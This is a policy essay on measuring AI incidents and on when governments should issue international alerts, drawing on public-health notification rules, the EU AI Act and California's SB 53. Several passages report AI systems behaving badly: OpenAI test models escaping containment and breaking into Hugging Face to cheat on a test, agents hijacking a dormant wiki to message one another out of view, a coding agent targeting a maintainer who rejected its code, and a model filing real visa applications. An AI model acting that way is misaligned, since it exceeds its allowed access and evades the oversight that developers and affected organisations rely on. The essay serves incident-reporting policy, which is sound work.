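The OECD's automated monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The same page gives the yield as about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. The models count a wide range of events as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Entries dated 12 November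 2026 include an Israeli company's unveiling of a cruise missile and a German start-up's $30 million funding round for drone software. Two more entries from that day both concern suspected cheating with AI glasses in South Korea's tax accountant exam.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people, and its unit of counting is even less uniform. One recent entry is about a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without hurting anybody. Another is about a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Each counts as one incident, as does the episode in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of about 6,700 of these images an hour. An epidemiologist would count patients, but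 it isn't clear whether the equivalent of a patient here is the image, the victim, the user or the chatbot.

A third collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident partly as something that "becomes public", as Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. By that definition, OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal was not an incident until September, three months after it happened. Agarwal and Nene also found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents the AI Incident Database held in May 2024, and that the most common sources were American and British news outlets.

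Even with a fixed definition, readers have to agree on how to apply it, just as laboratories have to agree on what counts as a positive test. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that checked whether eight language models agreed with expert reviewers, because the tracker relies on such models to classify the database's reports.

A rise in the number of recorded incidents does not necessarily mean that harm became more frequent. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from the 101 that Atherton (2025) listed for August to October 2025. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters in the new batch as measures of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked videos around the country's election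 and searched back through the local press. A different research project that summer would have produced a different cluster. Some of the events were also years old when they were added, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

The direction of the trend also depends on the denominator. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. According to a notice on the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, but neither measures how dangerous AI systems are to use, because the first has no denominator and the second divides by the volume of AI news, which depends on what editors find interesting.

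### How reports can double when nothing gets more dangerous

Three quantities determine how many reports arrive:

reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of being reported

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of users or miles driven. The incident rate, which people usually want to know, is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. For example, a chatbot might have 20 serious incidents per million users per year, of which the press reports one in twenty.

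| | Users | Incidents per million users | Incidents | Chance of being reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Second year, if the product is popular and in the news | 16 million | 20 | 320 | 6.25% | 20 |
| Second year, if the product gets more dangerous | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

In both versions of the second year, reports double. In one of them the chatbot is exactly as safe as before, but it has 60% more users and journalists are a quarter more likely to write about it (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). In the other, the chatbot has become twice as dangerous. Somebody who sees only the 20 reports can't tell which has happened, and would need to know, because the second version calls for an investigation of the product and the first may not. (The first is not harmless, though. It includes 120 more incidents than the year before.)

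The example also shows why an incomplete count is a bigger problem for AI incidents than for an outbreak. The number of people in a district barely changes in three weeks, and the share of patients whom doctors find often changes slowly, so most of the growth in reports comes from growth in the disease. With AI, the number of users and press interest can both change severalfold within a year, and nobody outside the company knows by how much. This makes the growth rate of AI incident reports hard to interpret. A reproduction number would usually be meaningless, because an invented citation in one lawyer's brief does not cause another in the next.

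A reporting law could fix one of the three quantities, the chance that an incident is reported. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for a system like those that collect reports of harm from medicines and medical devices. Reporting would be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest, partly because a broad duty might overwhelm the system with poor reports. This would push the chance of a severe event being reported towards 100%, provided that companies look for such events. A law would have to require data on exposure separately, as one in California does.

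### Testing the public health method on cars and deepfakes

In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues tried to overcome these problems with the statistical tools of disease surveillance. They aimed to assign each type of incident a phase rather than a precise rate. There were six phases: no evidence yet; rare; rapidly expanding; endemic (constantly present) and unmitigated; endemic but mitigated; and rare because mitigated. They applied the method to two sets of incidents from the AI Incident Database, 75 involving self-driving cars (July 2014 to February 2025) and 296 involving deepfakes (March 2017 to September 2025).

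The method first corrects for late reports. For cars, the average press report appeared 170 days after the event, so the latest months always appear to have fewer incidents than they did. If only a fifth of a month's incidents would normally have been reported by now, the correction multiplies that month's count by five.

It then adjusts for exposure. For cars, Abraham and colleagues had the number of miles driven autonomously in California. Deepfakes have no such record, so they used the popularity of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and let each star that users had awarded a program lose half its value every two years. They added Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention. The regression for deepfakes was:

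log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × search interest

Here t is time. The exposure term, which statisticians call an offset, has its coefficient fixed at one, so doubling exposure doubles the expected number of incidents. The other terms then describe incidents per unit of exposure.

The last step is to detect changes of phase. For cars, the main tool was a hidden Markov model, which treats each month as being in one of a few unobserved states, such as calm or crisis, and estimates the most likely state from the counts. For deepfakes, it was an algorithm that finds the dates when the average level shifts. Fixed rules about the level and trend then assign the phases.

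Autonomous vehicles allow a proper check of the press-based counts, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues ran the same analysis on these reports and on the press-based database, and compared the results for the months that both covered. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (r = 0.12, rising to only 0.20 after allowing for a two-month delay). They fell in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

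In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the official record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press-based record, the risk appeared to rise because journalists were writing about Cruise. An alert system that relied on the press would have reported a worsening problem just after the company had taken its cars off the road.

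The exposure data are less conclusive than Abraham and colleagues suggest. The database recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles, and the rate drifted downwards while the raw count stayed flat. They infer that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than more danger per mile. That is plausible, but chance could easily have produced the downward trend (p = 0.27). The rate also divides incidents from inside and outside California by miles driven only in California.

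The deepfake results depend even more on the choice of denominator. The raw count surged in 2023, but after adjustment the risk jumps in March 2022 and stays high for 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, although in their appendix they attribute a 2023 explosion of deepfakes to Roop. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most ever. Yet in a finer breakdown of the same data, the adjusted risk for those months is close to its long-run average because the programs had become so popular. Stars on GitHub are a weak guide to how many people are making deepfakes, so the near-average risk could reflect a real improvement or be an artefact. The period since March 2022 is also classed as "mitigated" under the six-phase rules but "unmitigated" under a simpler set that Abraham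 and colleagues prefer.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the database records what the press reports, that other analysts might draw the phases differently, and that the method gives an academic demonstration the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud. There were too few car incidents for the hidden Markov model to fit properly, and they gave it six states only to match the six phases. Mileage data cover just four years, so they classified the earlier period by raw counts. They conclude that no model of this kind can determine the phase by itself and that a panel of experts should do so with the model's help. In their demonstration, they read the incident reports and correctly identified Cruise's arrival and departure as turning points. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, because they did the reading themselves after analysing the official record.

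The more useful lesson for an alerting regime is that the Californian record has a case definition, a deadline and a denominator because a law required all three from a few companies that could lose their permits. A law could require the same for other kinds of AI service with identifiable operators.

### Rates that developers measure themselves

AI companies have the denominators that outsiders lack, and two have published something like a rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues put this at around 500,000 people. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs of "disempowerment", meaning that the conversation might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found that fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe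 potential for this, and that the share increased between late 2024 and late 2025.

These figures are much better than press counts because they don't depend on a journalist noticing anything. But we can't yet use them to judge whether ChatGPT or Claude is more harmful, because one company looked for a state of the user and the other for a property of the conversation. Even the boundaries of a single category are easy to blur. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning separately, at about 0.15%.

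The denominators also differ, because OpenAI divides by weekly users and Anthropic divides by conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is severe and that everyone has ten conversations a week. If the severe conversations are spread randomly across users, about 1% of users have one each week. If they all come from users whose every conversation is severe, 0.1% do. Converting one company's rate into the other's would require data on individual users, which neither figure includes.

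Accuracy matters more when the thing measured is so rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, these errors would add 0.1 percentage points to the result, which is only 0.07% in total. For this reason, a laboratory that introduced a test for a rare disease would have to publish the test's error rate, and other laboratories would check it.

The 0.07% measures how common signs of psychosis or mania are among ChatGPT users, not how often the chatbot makes anyone ill. Some users would have these conditions even if ChatGPT had never existed, and with so many users there must be a great many such people. To estimate how often the chatbot causes illness, researchers would need to compare similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, or the same people before and after a change to the model.

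### Harms that never start or stop

Psychological harm from chatbots also fits badly into a system built around events. Gomez and colleagues call it a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm that is spread across a large population and has no clear beginning or end. When they applied their own escalation criteria to it, they found that the answer to the questions about international spread is always yes, because the harm is always present in many countries. A permanent alert provides no useful information, but if the criteria exclude the condition, governments hear nothing about it however bad it gets.

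One proposal borrows a solution from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, so they set a tolerance and escalate only when losses exceed it. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed threshold. For this to work, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm and then measure them continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they do now.

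Public health already monitors diseases that persist or recur. Influenza returns every winter, and health agencies announce an epidemic when cases exceed the level they expect for the season. Malaria is constantly present in many countries, where the warning sign is an unusual number of cases. AI problems that are always present are equivalent to endemic disease, so their persistence alone is a poor objection to the health model. But AI lacks the years of consistent counts that health agencies use to calculate the expected level.

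The tolerance can't simply be a statistical threshold, as it often is for small outbreaks. With about 700 million weekly users, a rate of 0.07% corresponds to 490,000 people, and if cases occur independently, random variation from week to week is only about 700 people either way. A rise from 0.070% to 0.071% would add 7,000 people, ten times the usual variation. That would be overwhelming statistical evidence of a change, but the change might be that OpenAI had adjusted its detector or that students had gone back to university. Someone would have to decide how large a rise warrants an international warning, and companies would have to run the old detector alongside the new one whenever they updated it.

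Alerting only on change is also morally troubling, because a baseline of 490,000 people a week would trigger no alert as long as it stayed steady. A baseline that moves with recent data can also hide a slow deterioration, since each month looks normal next to the one before. This is a good reason to keep a fixed ceiling as well as a test for sudden changes. Governments should probably set the ceiling, because a company that chose its own would have a strong incentive to put it just above its current rate.

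### How much does an alert depend on counting?

A defender of the health model can reply that health counts are inaccurate too. Antibody surveys in the United States in spring 2020 suggested roughly ten times as many COVID-19 infections as official cases. In February 2020 the Chinese province of Hubei began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, and reported nearly 15,000 new cases in a day, most of them due to the new definition. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue that governments had to act on COVID-19 data that were too incomplete for precise estimates, and managed by thinking in phases.

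This reply is right that AI incident data shouldn't be rejected for failing a standard that epidemic counts don't meet. But health officials knew roughly how wrong their COVID-19 counts were because they could check them against antibody surveys, hospital admissions and deaths from all causes. AI incident counts can rarely be checked independently. California's collision reports are an exception, and the press-based count failed almost completely when Abraham and colleagues compared it with them.

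The stronger reply is that the first warning often needs no count. A single case of smallpox is enough to justify a warning, without a rate or a reproduction number. The Medicare breach was also a single event, and Australia needed to hear about it however many similar breaches had come before. The same goes for the theft of a dangerous model. The lack of denominators and growth rates therefore hardly hinders notification of sudden, serious events.

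Even smallpox needs a case definition. One case is enough to trigger a notification only because doctors know what smallpox looks like and a laboratory can confirm it. An AI regime could issue a first warning without most epidemiological calculations, but it would still have to define its notifiable events precisely enough for a company in California and a regulator in Kenya to recognise the same ones.

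Counts are essential for harms that build up gradually and for deciding when an emergency is over. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, after deaths and hospital admissions had been falling for more than a year. If an international body declared an emergency because chatbots were making more people ill, it would need similar counts over time to know when to end the emergency. Companies would need to have started collecting them, using a stable definition, before the rise began.

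## What could trigger an alert before harm is confirmed?

A trigger is the condition that obliges someone to send a notification. A trigger that requires deaths or a ruined power station will usually produce a warning too late for other countries to do much, while one that covers every odd thing an AI system does will produce more warnings than officials can read. Health officials mostly avoid both problems by using Annex 2's four questions and a short list of diseases they must always report. The July 2026 break-in at the technology company Hugging Face is a good test of whether the same approach would work for AI, because it was alarming but seems to have done little lasting damage.

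### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The agent had performed tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible.

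Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. The German broadcaster DW reports that the models used a lot of computing power to find a way onto the open internet, then targeted Hugging Face for help with the test, in effect trying to cheat. They compromised parts of the company's live systems but stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

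OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, published a technical account and let an outside group investigate. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as Zaheed Kara notes in a September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. There was no agreed channel for warning other governments. If there had been one, officials would have had to decide whether to use it during the five days when nobody outside OpenAI knew whose models these were or whether they were attacking anyone else.

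### Putting Annex 2's questions to an AI incident

Annex 2's question about seriousness is easy to adapt to AI incidents. Officials would ask about harm in general instead of harm to public health, and they could keep one of its most useful features, that an event can count as serious because of its potential even if few or no people are ill yet. An official could reasonably call the Hugging Face break-in serious. It did limited damage, but models that can get out of a test and into a technology company's live systems could do much more damage in a hospital's.

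Asking whether an event is unusual also works for AI incidents, at least at first. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". By the autumn it looked less unusual, because Google and Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins and OpenAI had found more of its own, but the next one would be no less dangerous. Once a disease is established, health officials can still compare an outbreak with the expected level of cases, but AI incidents rarely have an expected level.

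The question about international spread needs rewriting for AI, and a more useful version would ask whether containing the incident takes more than one country. In health, the original question separates diseases that will probably stay local from those that travelers could carry abroad. But almost any AI system connected to the internet could affect another country, so officials would nearly always answer yes. Asking whether the same failure could happen abroad is no better. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic mishap in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. A model could make the same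 mistake on any government's website, but no foreign government urgently needed to hear about this one.

The question about travel and trade restrictions identifies events that other governments are likely to react to, sensibly or not. Governments sometimes restrict AI services, as Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy. But these reactions are hard to predict, and a home state that feared a ban on its company's product would have a reason to answer no. Officials could instead ask whether people abroad need to protect themselves, such as by changing their passwords or deleting a compromised file.

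| Question, rewritten for AI | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | Theft of a dangerous model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious, or could it easily become so? | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does containing it take more than one country? | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Do people abroad need to protect themselves? | Probably, at first | No | Possibly |
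| Notify, if two answers are yes? | Probably | No | Yes |

The rewritten questions give sensible results for all three events, but the result for Hugging Face is fragile because only one of its four answers is a firm yes. The others depend on guesses about what the models might have done next or might have left in files that people around the world download. Doctors judging an unexplained pneumonia also have to guess, but they can base their guesses on the many other pneumonias they have seen.

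### Eight criteria in a flowchart

Under Annex 2, any two positive answers are enough. Gomez and colleagues instead apply their criteria in sequence, so a single answer can decide the outcome early. They designed and tested their flowchart before the Hugging Face break-in and did not assess that incident, but the public facts suggest the answers below.

| Criterion | What officials ask | Hugging Face break-in |
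|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident are we? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of incident? | Disputed |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably, loss of control |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably |
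| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Recognised, but probably below level 4 |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need international coordination? | Probably not |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | None known |
| 8. Near miss | Did it expose a weakness that other systems or countries may share? | Yes |

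An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation. Any other incident generally has to reach level 4 and need coordination across borders to be escalated. An incident that falls short of this leads to an alert if it exposes a shared weakness or otherwise matters to other countries. The remaining incidents lead to neither. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore lead to an escalation if it counts as a loss of control and to an alert if it doesn't.

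It might also get neither. The flowchart's second gate has no exclusions of its own and relies on those in existing law. Some lawyers think the EU AI Act does not apply to tests of unreleased models. If they are right, officials who followed the Act would discard the break-in before asking how dangerous it was. This seems like a design mistake. An alerting regime should set its own scope, because whether a company has broken a law is a different question from whether other countries need a warning.

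The third criterion is based on the list of diseases that states must always notify. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The last condition is often true of AI. A company may find that its model has explained how to make a nerve agent, but it can't see what the user does next. The police may find the user's laboratory and never learn that a chatbot helped.

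Smallpox is easy to confirm, and a case is extraordinary wherever it appears because nobody has caught the disease naturally since 1977. The theft of a model's weights comes fairly close, since it is rare and a company with good records can often confirm that someone copied the files. A model's help with weapons is harder to recognise, because many people ask about toxins for innocent reasons and someone has to judge how much the answer would help a person who meant harm.

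Loss of control is the trigger least like smallpox. After searching its old logs, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about possible incidents. If each of those had counted as a loss of control, the trigger would have required more than 100 international responses, many of them to events no worse than the Medicare breach. A narrower trigger would apply only when the developer cannot stop the model or does not know where it is running. The Hugging Face break-in would have met that test in the days before OpenAI identified its models, but might not have afterwards.

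### What the ten-incident test found

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten incidents to see at which gate each would have triggered a response and what evidence officials would have had at the time. Five led to escalation. In one, hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Two were Russian influence operations. In one of these, Russia's military intelligence agency funded the mass production of fake news with AI. In the other, a network of more than 280 websites linked to the agency planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. The remaining two were sexualised images that users made with Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users.

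Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software project's maintainer who had rejected its code.

The flowchart excluded three cases. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets was out of scope. OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting failed the causation test, because the chatbot was a possible source of warning and not a cause. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin also failed this test, because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI.

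The ricin case is the most worrying of these for a system meant to act early. The flowchart includes a question about the cause of an event, which Annex 2 does not, and confirming whether AI helped with a plot may take months. The system needs some filter, or it would receive reports of unrelated crimes and power cuts. Requiring reasonable suspicion that AI was involved would be enough to keep those out, and it would fit the definition of an AI emergency, which includes suspected cases.

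The test exposed several ways the criteria could miss an incident. One Grok image or one troubling conversation falls below the severity threshold, so officials notice the harm only if they assess many together. Even then, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm met the scale's numerical description of level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine these. Both were still recorded as escalations, on the grounds that the combined harm was severe. That is a reasonable judgement, but officials applying the scale strictly could have reached the opposite result.

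The espionage case raises a similar doubt. It triggered an immediate escalation, although the hackers did not steal the model's weights or, as far as anyone has reported, seek help with weapons of mass destruction. It meets the third criterion, loss of developer control, only if that includes misuse by a customer. Such a broad reading would also cover the Hugging Face break-in and much ordinary cybercrime.

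Ten cases chosen by the people who designed the flowchart can't show how reliable it is. Even a flowchart that misses 26% of grave incidents would have a 5% chance of catching all ten in a random sample (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The real sample was weaker evidence than a random one, because Gomez and colleagues picked the cases to cover particular kinds of risk, and the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. Also, no independent panel decided which incidents deserved escalation.

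The test is better evidence of faults than of reliability, since one clear counterexample shows that a rule has a gap. It provides almost no evidence about how often the flowchart would raise false alarms. Estimating that would require running it on hundreds of ordinary malfunctions, including some that looked serious at first but weren't. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently, and they suggest exercises with a wider group.

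### What the law counts as serious

Legislators have had little experience to draw on. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU and California now define incidents mostly by harm that has already occurred.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission presents the reporting duty for high-risk systems as a way to detect risks early, but the duty uses this definition, which works against that aim because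 it depends on harm.

California's SB 53 is narrower. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The only event that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

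Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and police recover the only copy a week later, before anyone is hurt. The developer would have no duty to report the theft under SB 53, and probably none under the AI Act's definition either, unless a court treated the theft itself as serious harm to property. Yet other governments would have badly wanted a warning during that week. The EU's Code of Practice has a rule on serious cybersecurity breaches that might cover the theft, but only for companies that have signed the code.

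The Code also mentions near misses, which the Act never does. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds three mentions, all concerning a company's assessment of its own risks. A signatory may therefore have to rethink its safety plans because of a near miss without having to report it to anyone.

Some of the thresholds would be hard to apply even after harm had occurred. A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether an incident infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's figures are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users and still falls below both of them. They prefer the EU's rules for banks, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states. Banks must also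 combine incidents that have the same root cause. These thresholds are practical because staff can check them within hours, but they too mostly measure disruption that has already begun. They would improve the reporting of harm but do little to trigger an alert during the week in which the thief has the weights.

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the AI Act's definition badly. Fischer and Presta point out that it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They think the definition arguably doesn't cover it, and they link in support to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. But in that article, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the break-in was reportable and that future incidents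 may not be. Both pairs of authors worry that the Act may not cover the next case.

The best argument for a duty may be that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and that OpenAI signed a Code with a deadline for reporting them. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition.

OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply to the test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the break-in likely falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming this, since the Act may cover models they never release. The exemption presumably exists so that researchers can experiment freely, but that reason is much weaker once the models are inside somebody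 else's computers. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and a court might not apply it to an escape.

OpenAI's conduct doesn't reveal where it thinks the threshold lies. In September, independent researchers alleged that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Henning writes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on this with the AI Office, and suggests that it may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

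In another incident, this one in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI reported the incident, but Henning writes that it did not. If OpenAI did file a report, it interpreted the reporting duty broadly, because taking over an abandoned wiki to exchange messages fits the Act's definition even less than the Hugging Face break-in does.

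The AI Office acted before lawyers had settled these questions. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and the Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies by late August.

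OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

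Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies face fines if they fail to answer the Office's requests for information or give incomplete or misleading answers, and that the Office can go on to evaluate a model itself. WHO has no comparable powers when it asks a government to verify a report.

According to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. These could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Five months is not slow for an investigation that could end in a large fine. But an alerting body would need to ask on the first day where the incidents had affected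 the EU, and it should be able to ask without first establishing that the company had a legal duty to report.

### The cost of warning early

Any alert triggered before harm is confirmed will sometimes be a false alarm. In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and a few hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder linked to the vaccine. The damage came from the size of the response rather than from reporting the soldier's death.

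The same evidence can justify a warning without justifying drastic action. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI systems break out of tests 1,000 times a year and that five of these breakouts are the start of an emergency. A trigger that catches all five and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces about 105 warnings, of which one in 21 is real. If early action saves $1 billion in a real emergency, acting on a warning is worth about $48 million on average, before costs. Governments should therefore check every warning if a check costs several of them $1 million in staff time, but the trigger alone would not justify shutting down a model that businesses around the world depend on if that would cost $500 million. The real gap between these two costs is probably also large.

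The health system already separates notification from the declaration of an emergency. WHO assesses hundreds of events a year, but it declared only eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024. An AI regime could likewise set a low threshold for notification and a high one for declaring an emergency. The flowchart partly does this by distinguishing an alert from an escalation. However, its third criterion skips the alert and goes straight to escalation, which is another reason to define loss of control narrowly.

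Even warnings that take little effort can do harm if there are too many of them, because officials who have checked twenty false alarms may not look hard at the next one. If the law punishes companies for missing a report but not for sending a needless one, a cautious lawyer will advise them to report everything. When EU data protection law began to require reports of serious data breaches in 2018, Britain's regulator was soon getting about 500 calls a week and judged that around a third of them concerned breaches below the reporting threshold. AI companies could produce far more reports than that, since their own models can write them at almost no cost.

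The United States may soon learn how serious this problem is. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new task force on advanced AI said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put a defence official in charge of designing a process for flagging breaches, hacks and other incidents. Taken literally, "incidents involving their models" could include many trivial malfunctions, so the process will need a threshold.

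Kara, in the GovAI brief, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and including incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would also increase the risk of overload, which led Gailmard and colleagues to favour mandatory reporting only for narrowly defined, severe events. The two positions are compatible if the deadlines differ. Companies could be required to report a short list of events within hours, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights or an agent they cannot stop, and other near misses once a month.

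Kara also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The EU has taken a small step in this direction with a reporting template that makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). That should make companies somewhat less afraid to report, though it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in a report against them.

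Anthropic's visa applications would belong in a monthly batch. Someone would still have to read the batches promptly and compare each company's with the others', because several harmless breakouts from the same kind of test may be the only warning before a harmful one.

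## Can governments share a warning when the facts are security-sensitive?

Near-miss reports would describe how an AI agent got out of a test or into someone else's computers, which would help a regulator prevent the next breakout but could also help somebody cause one. Warnings between governments carry the same risk, and some recipients will be rivals of the sender. But the reasons for secrecy don't apply equally to every kind of fact in an alert, so governments may still be able to share some of them.

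### What is there to hide?

Some details would help attackers, especially the method of a break-in. Even safety advice can reveal part of the method, since telling hospitals to turn off a particular software feature hints at where the flaw is. This reason for secrecy largely disappears once most users have installed a fix.

Other details would show rivals how capable a country's models are. If a government reported that a model had found an unknown flaw in an operating system within an hour, a rival could learn what that model can do, and perhaps what the government's intelligence agencies can do with it. The government therefore has a reason to withhold the description of the model until the rival has one as good.

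Companies also have trade secrets, such as their training methods. Investigators will eventually want to know why the model misbehaved, and the explanation may involve these secrets, but the secrets hardly matter to a first warning.

| Part of the alert | Could it help attackers? | Could it show rivals a model's abilities? | Could it expose trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That something happened, when and in which countries | Rarely | Slightly | No |
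| Who is at risk and what they should do | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Traces to look for, such as the agent's internet addresses | Rarely | No | No |
| How the agent got in | Yes, until there is a fix | Often | Rarely |
| What the model can do, and how fast | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Training methods and full logs | Often | Yes | Yes |

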